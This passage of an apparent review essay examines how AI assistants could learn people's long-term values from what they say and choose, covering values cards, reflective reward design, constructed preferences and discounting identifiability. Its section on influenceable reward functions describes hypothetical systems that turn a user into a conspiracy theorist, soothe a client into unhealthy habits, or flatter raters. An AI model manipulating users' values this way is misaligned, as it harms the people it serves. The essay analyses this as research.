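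Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading value in each context using PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other arrows point to. Suppose participants agree that value A is wiser than B and that D is wiser than A. Counting arrows would leave A and D tied with one each. PageRank, with its usual settings, scores D at 0.47, A at 0.34 and B at 0.18, because the arrow from A to D passes on some of the support that A received from B. This ranking assumes that people who accept each step would also accept the two together, and the paper has only limited evidence for that.

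### What 500 Americans made of it

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages to a chatbot and described what the chatbot should consider in its reply. The messages were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent who wanted to know how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and the weapons that the January 6th rioters used. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

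Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. Those who had opened with an ideological slogan felt, as much as everyone else did, that their cards expressed what they cared about. In 60 conversations about abortion, the participant had considered having an abortion or had had one. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The method can therefore give weight to relevant experience without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are.

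These results show that people accept the process, which is useful if the aim is a set of values that a divided public can agree on. They are weaker evidence that the cards are accurate, because none of them measures whether a card matches how the participant lives. The paper argues that values in this format are harder to fake than slogans, because people learn what to attend to only by regularly living by a value. That is plausible when someone writes a card alone, but here a language model helps write it, and the model could supply those details from the many descriptions of values such as honesty in its training data.

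The same model also writes the stories, and is meant to make each move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that this could bias the votes and that more work is needed on how much a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to write stories in both directions for every pair of values and see whether participants reject the reversed ones.

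### The argument for thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Klingefjord, Lowe, Edelman and many others, generalises this approach. It calls for "thick models of value", which would have enough structure to distinguish values from other influences on choice and to represent why a value matters and how it relates to others. It compares these models with two existing approaches, preferences and plain text.

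Preferences alone can't distinguish loving film from finding an app hard to put down. Economists have proposed corrections, such as excluding choices influenced by addiction, but the paper points out that somebody has to decide which conditions count as distorting, and the preferences themselves don't settle this. A preference ranking also can't record that someone values honesty because it enables trust, sees family as part of a flourishing life, or looks after their health to be there for their children.

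Plain text can express such relations but doesn't define them precisely. A system told to "be helpful" could reasonably give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts. Text from long conversations with an AI system can also contain suggestions from the system that the user merely went along with.

There are several ways to make a model thicker. It could accept only criteria that are part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth as a means to other things. It could require a value to come from dealing with real moral situations, or to remain useful across many points of view. It could require each new value to improve on an old one. If honesty and tact conflict, for instance, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first. With a model like this, an assistant helping someone with their health might discover that they want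 vitality and joy, and don't much care about living as long as possible.

The argument against preferences is convincing, but thick models also depend on somebody's judgement about what to count. A person who judges how well they have lived by how much their fortune grows has a long-term concern that shapes their choices, and a designer who assumes that wealth is only a means would miss it. An answer can also fit the format of a values card perfectly and still be untrue, as when someone gives a self-flattering account of their own honesty. The paper lists "still mostly theoretical" and "few existing implementations" among the problems with thick models.

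### Does reflection improve predictions?

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested whether a conversation that prompts people to reflect helps a system predict their judgements. In the first of two studies, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent collect apples on a small grid that it shared with three other agents, each with its own orchard. Each participant had to teach the system what they personally meant by "respectful" behaviour.

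The system first shows the person a varied set of examples and asks them to comment on each. A language model, GPT-3.5 in these studies, then suggests which features the person seems to be using and which others they might consider, and the person responds. Next, the system looks for the example it is least sure about, using the formula

U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

where each P is the probability that the language model gives to that label. An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, and one with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the system would ask about the 0.55 example. Finally, the model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples. In effect, the conversation serves as a reward function in words.

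After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked the system's predictions on 20 it hadn't used. It averaged 68%, against 59% for a version that collected comments on examples without the reflective dialogue. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to harm one group or another, and the system averaged 65%, against 53% for the version without the dialogue. With so few people, the true improvement could be from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

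On the car dilemmas, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels did better than the reflective system, reaching 79%, although the reflective system had seen only six examples. On respect, the same kind of network reached only 59%, and one trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, no better than guessing. The participants evidently meant different things by the word. One considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. So reflection seems most useful when people disagree and there are few examples of each person's judgements, as there are for most long-term concerns.

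The system's suggestions also led at least five of the 21 participants to reconsider their definition of respect. Blair and colleagues consider this a benefit because, they argue, people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences instead of recalling existing ones. But it makes it harder to learn what a person valued before the conversation. Participants labelled the scenarios afterwards, so if the system had persuaded someone to adopt a new definition, their labels would have been easier for it to predict. Another participant judged several of the harder car dilemmas on "first instinct" or "vibes", and would probably have made up any detailed reasons for those judgements afterwards. The study also compares what people said in a conversation with what they said shortly after it, about situations in which they had nothing at stake.

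### Values for next year and for tonight

A better test is whether people's stated values predict anything outside the conversation. In *When values matter*, Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues (2009) ran four experiments on values and intentions. According to *Manipulating the odds*, a later paper on cheating, participants reported their values and then read eleven hypothetical situations, each with a behaviour that fitted one of the values. Their values predicted what they intended to do in the distant future better than what they intended to do soon. In the third experiment, concerns about feasibility predicted their intentions for the nearer situations. Eyal and colleagues' explanation is that values are abstract, and people think about distant events more abstractly.

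Those who favour asking people could say that when a choice is far off, tonight's tiredness and temptation don't affect the answer, so it shows what the person really cares about. But the person also doesn't have to give anything up yet. It is easy to promise to volunteer next year, and the promise makes a good impression now.

The economist Robin Hanson prefers the less flattering interpretation. In *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that what psychologists call values are ideals, or abstract goals that people "verbally, and usually proudly, embrace". He discusses a study that asked people questions such as how far they would go out of their way to recycle a phone battery. People prompted to think abstractly gave answers closer to their values, while people who received no prompt answered like those prompted to think concretely. Hanson concludes that concrete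 thinking is our usual mode. He suggests that abstract thinking is designed more for talking and concrete thinking more for doing.

In another post, *Beware Far Values*, Hanson goes further. He argues that if people balance values against practical constraints about right in near choices, and give values much more weight in distant ones without good reason, then their distant answers overrate those values. This assumes that near choices are sound, but a lapse is likely in the viewer's choice at midnight, so we can't use that choice as the standard for judging what they say at breakfast. Hanson also leaves the matter open, asking in what sense, if any, people who behave this way are mistaken about what they want.

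He is right that stated values often fail to predict what people do. He quotes a research summary that includes a study of seminary students on their way to give a talk. The study found no correlation between the students' values and whether they helped someone. In another study, values failed to predict even people's intentions in about a quarter of the hypothetical situations. People can also fail to act on their intentions, which weakens the connection further. Suppose values have a correlation of 0.5 with intentions, and intentions have a correlation of 0.5 with actions. If values affect actions only through intentions, their correlation with actions is 0.25, so they account for only about 6% of the variation in what people do.

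Someone who fails to act on a value may still sincerely hold it. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009), people divided points between groups more equally after thinking about a typical example of equality than after thinking about an unusual one or just being reminded of the value. Some people may therefore not notice when a situation calls for a value they hold. This is a reason to ask about concrete cases as well as general principles, although the answer may then depend on which case the interviewer picks.

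### How people see their own values across life

When an assistant asks someone about the next ten years, the answer is partly a forecast. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020) reports four studies in which 934 people rated how important various values had been to them in the past, were now, and would be in the future. The ratings ran from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The studies used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, which arranges values in a circle with competing ones opposite each other. Concern for others is opposite personal success, and openness to new experience is opposite tradition and restraint.

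Studies that follow people over time find that when one value becomes more important, the opposing value tends to become less important. Foad's younger participants expected no such trade-off. They thought equality and helpfulness would matter more to them in future, and so would wealth and power. Participants over 35 generally expected personal success to matter less, and most expected concern for others to matter more. A young person could therefore sincerely tell an assistant about two long-term concerns without realising how much they compete. The assistant would still have to find out how the person settles trade-offs between them.

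The answers also varied with the form of the question. In the second study, some of the 92 students rated only their present values, while others rated past, present and future side by side. The average rating for present openness was 4.03 in the first group and 5.02 in the second. Concern for others hardly differed, at 5.24 and 5.37. An assistant that used the longer questionnaire might plan a more adventurous year for someone than one that used the shorter version.

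The fourth study, of 520 members of the public, also asked about intentions. People's intentions to pursue success and influence depended far more on how much they expected to value these things in the future than on how much they valued them now (standardised effects of 0.68 and −0.25). For tradition, present values were the better predictor. After adjusting for some people's tendency to rate everything highly, Foad and colleagues found that expected future values improved predictions of people's intentions for all four groups of values. This suggests that an assistant planning far ahead should ask people directly what they expect to value. However, people reported their values and intentions in the same questionnaire, so a wish to appear consistent could explain part of the result. Foad and colleagues recommend following people over time to see whether their expected values predict what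 they actually do.

### Combining answers with behaviour

An assistant can use what people say together with what they do. Suppose it thinks the viewer's late nights are equally likely to be lapses or something the viewer is content with. At breakfast, the viewer says they wish they had gone to bed. A viewer who had lapsed might say this 90% of the time, and a contented one might say it 45% of the time because early nights sound responsible. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a lapse rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.45), or 0.67. Asking again the next day would add little, because a viewer who said this to sound responsible would say it again.

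The assistant would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as whether the viewer accepts an offer to turn the television off at midnight from now on. If 60% of viewers who lapse would accept, and 10% of contented viewers, then acceptance raises the probability of a lapse to 0.92. The two pieces of evidence work well together because they are subject to different errors. A wish to look good distorts what people say at breakfast, but has less influence on whether they accept an offer that will end their late-night videos.

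The four percentages in this example amount to a planner, and the assistant would need a source for them. But estimating how often people exaggerate their wish for an early night is a much smaller task than modelling every kind of mistake they make. The method is harder to apply to a concern like being a good parent, because there may be no similar offer to help confirm what the person says.

To show that reflective answers track values better than choices do, researchers would need to compare both with a separate measure. They could interview people about their evenings, log the same people's choices, and then have everyone live for some months with a television that turns itself off at midnight and for some months with one that doesn't. At the end, each person would pay a small amount to keep the arrangement they preferred. If the interviews predicted these decisions better than the logs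 did, and still did so when the interviewer changed the wording and order of the questions, that would be good evidence for asking people what they endorse. If the interviews predicted only what people said in other interviews, Hanson's explanation would fit just as well. Such a test could cover sleep, exercise or spending, but not careers, because people can't spend ten years in each of two careers before choosing between them.

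## The view that the whole structure should not be inferred

Inferring values from choices and asking people about their values both assume that a person has a structure of values to find. Some researchers doubt this, because people form many preferences only when they have to choose, and keep revising them afterwards. Others think that even if the structure exists, an assistant doesn't need to know it, and can help with immediate goals while leaving the larger questions to the person.

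### Preferences that people construct when asked

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it when they need it, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of consulting a stable ranking. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from several fields that people construct preferences this way. People like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures contain the same information. People's apparent preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

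In the classic experiment on prices, published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair gave a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize, much like an 8 in 9 chance of $4 and a 1 in 9 chance of $40. Participants chose a bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. An observer would infer opposite preferences from these participants' choices and from their prices. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they name a price.

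Some preferences stay the same whatever method is used to elicit them. Almost nobody would choose a 1 in 9 chance of $4 over an 8 in 9 chance of $40. Preferences mostly reverse when two options are close in overall worth and good in different ways. This is a problem for value learning because choices between short-term and long-term concerns are often like this. An evening's rest, for example, is harder to compare with a career than one bet is with another.

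*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the output of a process and values are among its inputs. It suggests modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value that seems relevant, tries to put these evaluations on a common scale for the situation at hand, and acts on the result. The evening student might judge tonight's class by how tiring it will be and by whether skipping it would break a commitment, then decide how much each matters tonight. On this account, people work out the summary of their evaluations for the occasion.

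Sometimes people can't work out which option they prefer. Zhi-Xuan et al. give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus for moving would be enough to decide it, and it probably wouldn't be. Yet the person has to live somewhere, and an observer who assumes that everyone has a complete ranking will interpret whatever they do as a preference.

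### Values that change or haven't formed yet

Values also change over longer periods. Some changes come from learning facts or thinking harder, and an assistant could allow for these by aiming at what a person would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think others are genuine changes of value. People drift in what they value, deliberately practise an art so that they can appreciate it, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A film lover who has a child and loses interest in films hasn't discovered that their old taste was a mistake, so more information wouldn't determine which set of preferences an assistant should serve.

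Other values haven't formed yet. *What is narrow value learning?* points out that people in new situations often haven't developed criteria for judging those situations. Someone whose parents are young and healthy may have no view on how much of their career they would give up to look after them. Even a perfect model of how this person plans couldn't reveal a trade-off they have never made.

It is hard to measure how much this happens, because answers can vary without any change in values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as life expectancy, number of children and past drinking. The study analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice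 in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on the harder ones.

That alone is no evidence against fixed values, because a Boltzmann-rational person with fixed values also makes more errors when two options are close. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session, and the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. This is better evidence of change, since the gap between sessions wouldn't matter if participants had fixed values and made random errors. But some participants seemed to consider fewer features as time went on, which could reflect either a more settled view or boredom with the task. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but they acknowledge that it is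 hard to tell the two apart from choices alone.

Even slow change matters for an assistant that serves someone for decades. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system that holds people closely to their past preferences will become steadily more misaligned as their circumstances change.

### Systems that alter the values they learn

An assistant can also cause the changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual formal set-up so that a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can alter. One natural goal for such a system is to satisfy the person at every moment, by their standards at that moment:

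total = R_θ₀(first action) + R_θ₁(second action) + R_θ₂(third action) + …

Here θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start, θ₁ their state of mind one step later, and so on. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the total will convert him. The system doesn't need to aim at changing his mind, because the change is part of the highest-scoring plan.

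The numbers are invented, so the example demonstrates an incentive and not how often real systems act on it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. (A related incentive, to flatter users who rate a system's answers, arises when developers train on those ratings.)

An obvious alternative is to judge everything by the person's initial standards. This would protect the user above, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. The paper also describes a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. Some reward undesirable influence, while others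 are so cautious that they rule out doing anything in many situations.

They also observe that we can't tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. The same numbers could describe someone who dislikes opera until an assistant gets them used to it, and many people would consider that a favour. To object to one case and not the other, we need information that isn't in the reward functions.

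### Constructive alignment and the verdict at the end

Kanwal and Tran think that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and that designers should aim to govern it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. For the student, these might be resting tonight, passing the course, being someone who keeps commitments, and helping others. All four layers make up the person's preference state, θ, which changes as they use the system:

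(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

How the world (x), the person's preferences (θ) and their beliefs (b) change depends on their current state, on what the system does (a), and on how it presents information and options (m). The whole path of these changes matters for alignment, so the proposal limits which paths are acceptable while the system tries to improve the person's well-being.

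One constraint limits conflict between the layers. Another limits how far and how fast the system can move someone's preferences away from where they would have gone under some baseline. The system must also avoid making factual errors worse, and it should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. The remaining constraint, which Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, concerns the person's verdict at the end:

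D(path; θ_T) ≤ ε

D is how dissatisfied the person is with the path when they look back on it from their final preference state, θ_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. This limit would rule out a plan that someone enjoyed throughout and then regretted.

But the person who gives this verdict has been partly shaped by the path. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises it more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. The path passes the endorsement test, though her earlier self might have been horrified by it.

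Giving her earlier self a veto would prevent this, but it would also prevent a lot of ordinary growth, since few 15-year-olds would approve of everything they will want at 40. The limit on influence is more promising. It could rule out a year of soothing talk, as long as the baseline is what would have happened without the assistant. But it might also rule out a good teacher, so Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline for educational systems. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction. The choice of baseline therefore determines the answer in many of the hard cases, and designers can't make that choice from the person's final endorsement.

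Endorsement by a changed person is better evidence if it passes two checks. We could tell the woman how the assistant influenced her and why, and see whether she still approves. We could also stop the influence and see whether her new preferences last. The conspiracy theorist would fail the second check, because in the example he returns to his original views once the system leaves him alone. Someone who had learned to love opera would probably pass both. Neither check helps if the influence has permanently left a person unable to care how they changed, so endorsement alone can't justify a change, though it can support one.

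In their proposal, Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure each layer, how to set the tolerances and how to estimate a preference state that nobody can observe directly. To enforce the constraint on conflict between layers, an assistant would need to know what the layers contain, so it would still face much of the inference problem that the proposal was supposed to replace.

### Change, or learning about values already held

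John Wentworth and David Lorell interpret apparent changes in values differently in their 2024 essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. People often say that they thought they wanted something but were disappointed when they got it, or that they once pursued a goal because of a social script. Wentworth and Lorell point out that these are statements about beliefs. They conclude that people have a mental map of their own values and update it using the reward signals their brains produce as evidence.

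In one example, a person tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys it. When they learn that it is made of ant larvae, they feel disgust and value it less. They then remember that people are averse to eating insects whatever their values. The disgust therefore isn't much evidence about what they value, so they partly reverse the downgrade.

This is how ordinary evidence works. Suppose the person starts with a probability of 0.5 that they value the dish. If disgust has a probability of 0.9 when they don't value a food and 0.2 when they do, feeling it lowers the probability that they value the dish to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18. But if an aversion to insects would produce disgust with a probability of 0.9 in either case, feeling it leaves the probability that they value the dish at 0.5.

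If Wentworth and Lorell are right, an assistant could treat a person's changes of mind as improving estimates of something more stable, which it could still try to learn. That would be hard, because the essay defines values as a structure inside the mind and treats choices, statements and momentary pleasure as proxies that sometimes fail. The follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, adds that values are "fictional", in the sense that people can learn facts about them, as they can about Harry Potter, even though values don't represent anything in the physical world.

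We could distinguish discovery from change by asking whether different experiences would lead the same person to the same values. Suppose someone takes up carpentry at 40 and loves it. If they would also have loved it at 20, with or without training as a lawyer first, it is natural to say they discovered something about themselves. If they would have been just as happy staying in law, their values probably depended on the route they took. This is hard to test for careers, because nobody can live through both routes, but easier for tastes in food. Even where values can be discovered, an assistant that decides which experiences someone has also decides what evidence they get about themselves. Wentworth and Lorell's reply therefore weakens the argument that there are no values to discover, but does not resolve the worry about the assistant's influence.

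### Helping only with nearby goals

The other reason for not inferring the whole structure applies even if values are stable. Christiano's 2015 essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious system learns what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it after they die. It might pursue goals very different from the person's current ones for months or years if it expected this to serve their real aims better. A narrow system learns the goals the person is already pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment, and helps with those. An ambitious assistant might decide that the viewer stays up because their job leaves no free time, and start looking for another job for them. A narrow one would set the alarm, and would dim the lights at midnight if the viewer had asked for help getting to bed.

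Narrow learning avoids many of the problems with inference. People buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework usually know how to weigh the things that matter, such as quality against cost, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can represent what people want in each of these contexts. They warn that a model learned in one context is unlikely to work in another, but a narrow system doesn't need it to, because it doesn't try to infer a person's other wishes from the groceries they buy.

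Another reason to leave abstract values to people is practical, since such values give little guidance on what to do. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region but brings it jobs. One person can defend the factory because they care about the community, and another can oppose it for the same reason. An assistant that correctly inferred that its user cares about the community still couldn't determine which side to help.

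Christiano himself worries that the narrow approach may not be enough. A sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than any person would, and people will eventually want to use them. Such a plan may not resemble anything people are doing now, so judging it requires knowing what they want in the long run. His partial answer is that some short-term goals are useful for almost any future, such as staying in control of one's AI systems and better understanding the world and what one wants. A narrow system could pursue these with all its ability and let people work out their final aims. This seems a reasonable way to postpone the problem, but it doesn't help with decisions that can't wait, such as whether to have children.

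Short-term goals also conflict. Suppose the student asks an assistant to keep Tuesday evenings free for class, deal promptly with requests from their manager, and make sure they get seven hours' sleep. One Tuesday afternoon, the manager wants a long report by the morning. Each goal is clear, but the assistant can't achieve all three, and the goals themselves don't determine which one to give up. That depends on the student's summary, which includes the long-term concerns that the narrow approach was supposed to leave out.

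The assistant should ask the person about a decision like this. But asking every time would be tiresome, because five goals that compete for the same evening have ten pairs that could conflict, and ten goals have 45. Any default rule for the conflicts it doesn't ask about acts as a summary of the person's values that nobody chose. For instance, a rule that puts the most urgent task first will favour goals with deadlines over goals without them, such as being a good parent.

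A narrow system can also mistake a temporary compromise for a lasting preference. Tzeng and Dignum imagine an employee who values honesty but whose manager tells them to withhold some information from a client during negotiations. An assistant that learned only from the negotiations might keep drafting evasive emails after they ended. Tzeng and Dignum think people tend to return to their values over longer periods, and conclude that AI systems should reason about values over the long term. Their example suggests that an assistant needs at least a rough idea of the upper levels, if only to recognise when someone's current behaviour is an exception.

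### The assistant's role, and what developers ask for

As a compromise, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow an ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on, instead of trying to satisfy its user's preferences as fully as possible. A good assistant allows for being wrong about what someone wants, and is careful about applying what it learned in one context to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It sometimes puts a person's values ahead of an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. Such an assistant still has to learn about its user, but its role determines how it should use what it learns.

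AI developers' published guidance for their own models is broadly similar. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes what a person immediately wants from the deeper goal behind the request. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model should mention other bugs it notices. This is close to narrow value learning, because the deeper goal is only one step beyond the request. Under the constitution, the model should also respect people's right to make their own decisions, and give appropriate weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Reliance on the model is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Those who want to ask people what they value favour the same standard.

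OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, tells models to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. A model may push back if a request goes against the user's best interests, judged by the user's own long-term goals, but it should respect their final decision. This resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant, and leaves the summary to the user. Neither company asks its models to work out a person's complete structure of values and act on it. But a model needs some idea of a person's flourishing and long-term goals to weigh the first or notice a conflict with the second, and a user who asks for one more video at 1 a.m. may not have mentioned either.

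## Whether choices can tell a long-term value from a lapse

An assistant that pushes back when its user asks for one more video needs a reason to think the request is a lapse. The most promising evidence in behaviour is inconsistency. Someone who makes a plan, pays for it and then abandons it seems to want different things at different times. If an observer could show that the plan was closer to what the person wants on the whole, they could identify both a long-term value and the lapses from it in the person's behaviour. But people also abandon plans for reasons other than putting the present first.

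### A gym membership, step by step

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the example of a gym. A person first chooses between buying a membership, with a reward of −1, and going home, with a reward of 0. If she buys the membership, she then chooses between exercising, with a reward of −16, and going home, again with a reward of 0. If she exercises, she then gets a benefit worth 30. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward t steps away gets the weight 1/(1 + t).

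Seen from the start, buying and exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Going straight home is worth 0, and buying and then going home is worth −1, so her best plan is to buy and exercise. Once she has the membership, however, the effort is immediate and the benefit is one step away. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so she goes home, although nothing about the gym has changed.

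An exponential discounter would never buy the membership and then skip the exercise. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16γ + 30γ², which is positive only if γ is above about 0.59. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30γ, which is positive if γ is above about 0.53. So anyone patient enough to buy the membership is also patient enough to use it. The same holds for other rewards, as long as the membership costs something and is useless to someone who stays at home, because an exponential discounter pays only if she expects to exercise, and she ranks exercising and going home the same way at the door as she did in advance.

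Buying a membership and not going therefore shows that the person doesn't discount exponentially, made a random error, or had the wrong expectations. Suppose she does discount exponentially, with γ = 0.9, and expects the effort of exercising to be worth −16 when it is really worth −28. She values the plan at 8.9, so she buys. At the door she discovers that exercising is worth −28 + 27 = −1, and she goes home. She makes the same choices as the hyperbolic discounter, but her mistake was buying the membership, and going home wasn't a lapse. An assistant would urge her to go if it attributed her choices to impatience, but would help her cancel if it attributed them to a wrong forecast.

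### Resolute, naive and sophisticated people

Skalse and Abate distinguish three types of people whose preferences change in this way. They add a resolute type to the naive and sophisticated types that Evans and colleagues distinguished with the restaurants. A naive person doesn't foresee her change of mind, so she buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that the membership would be a waste of money and doesn't buy it. A resolute person sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. Under exponential discounting, all three behave identically.

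In this example, only the naive person's behaviour looks inconsistent. The resolute person acts just like a patient exponential discounter, and the sophisticated person acts like an impatient one or like someone with no interest in fitness. An observer who looks for broken plans will therefore miss people who don't make plans because they expect to break them.

To study what an observer can infer, Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann-style errors to each type. With β = 1, the naive person buys 73% of the time, because buying looks better by 1, and exercises 27% of the time once she has bought. If the observer knows β, k, the fee and that she is naive, and assumes that going home is worth 0 with or without a membership, the two percentages give two equations whose only solution is −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit. So under strong assumptions, an observer can infer from behaviour a long-term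 benefit that the person rarely acts on.

The same assumptions are not enough to identify the sophisticated person's values. She buys 27% of the time and, if she does buy, exercises 27% of the time. She expects to go home, so her decision about buying depends only on the fee and gives no evidence about how she values exercise. Rewards of −16 and 30 fit her behaviour, but so do −6 and 10. With −16 and 30, she would like to commit in advance to exercising. With −6 and 10, the whole plan is worth about −0.7 at the start, so she wouldn't want to exercise even then. We can't tell from these choices whether she has a long-term wish to exercise but expects not to, or has no such wish.

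### Why behaviour may not determine the best plan

Without the assumptions about the fee and going home, the naive person's rewards can't be identified from behaviour either. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the rewards of naive and sophisticated people only up to a version of the potentials discussed earlier. They have no exact result for resolute people, whose choice in a given state can depend on how long they took to reach it.

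This ambiguity matters if the observer wants to plan for someone more patiently than that person plans for themselves. We can apply the proof's construction to the gym example. Ana has the rewards from the original example. Ben loves signing up, but once he has a membership he finds both exercising and going home very unpleasant.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 20 |
| Exercising | −16 | −58 |
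| Going home after buying | 0 | −42 |
| Enjoying the benefit | 30 | 30 |
| Buying and exercising, seen from the start | 1 | 20 − 29 + 10 = 1 |
| Buying and going home, seen from the start | −1 | 20 − 21 = −1 |
| Advantage of exercising once at the door | −1 | −43 − (−42) = −1 |
| Buying and exercising, with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −7.9 |

Ana and Ben both discount hyperbolically with k = 1, and they behave identically if both are naive, both are sophisticated, or both are resolute. But an assistant that judged their lives with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 should get Ana to the gym and keep Ben from joining. It couldn't tell whether it was serving Ana or Ben, however long it watched them at this gym.

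The general theorem covers all three types of person. For any reward function and almost any environment, there is another reward function that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with γ. The exception is when the person's weight on the next step equals γ, which for Ana and Ben means γ = 0.5.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. Without an end, hyperbolically discounted totals can be infinite, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The person must also be able to make at least one state more or less likely, as in nearly any real decision. The theorem holds even if the observer has unlimited data and knows how the environment works, how the person discounts and how reliably they choose. It therefore applies even when the planner is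 known, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

But the theorem doesn't rule out every inference about what is best. It concerns an observer who applies a different discount function from the person's and is willing to consider any reward function. Most people would dismiss Ben's bizarre rewards without any data. Assuming that going home feels the same with or without a membership is enough to rule them out.

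### Watching the same person elsewhere

A second environment could also distinguish Ana from Ben. Suppose another gym starts its memberships one step after purchase, and nothing good or bad happens during the wait. Seen from the start, buying and exercising is now worth −1 − 16/3 + 30/4, or about 1.2, to Ana. It is worth 20 − 58/3 + 30/4, or about 8.2, to Ben, because his unpleasant experiences are further away. If both are naive with β = 1, Ana buys about 76% of the time and Ben almost always does.

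Skalse and Abate mention that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch use several environments to reduce the ambiguity in rewards, though their work assumes exponential discounting. The idea is that a potential which leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment will usually change it in another. An assistant could do the same by comparing the viewer's evenings during term time, on holiday and at a friend's house without a television.

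The method assumes that a person's rewards are the same in every environment. If a holiday makes videos more enjoyable, the observer may mistake this change in taste for evidence about a fixed taste. This is a serious worry because there is evidence that people construct preferences to suit the occasion. The observer can also see long-term choices in far fewer environments. A person may buy several gym memberships in ten years, but most people don't choose a career under several different sets of conditions.

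### Finding out how much someone discounts

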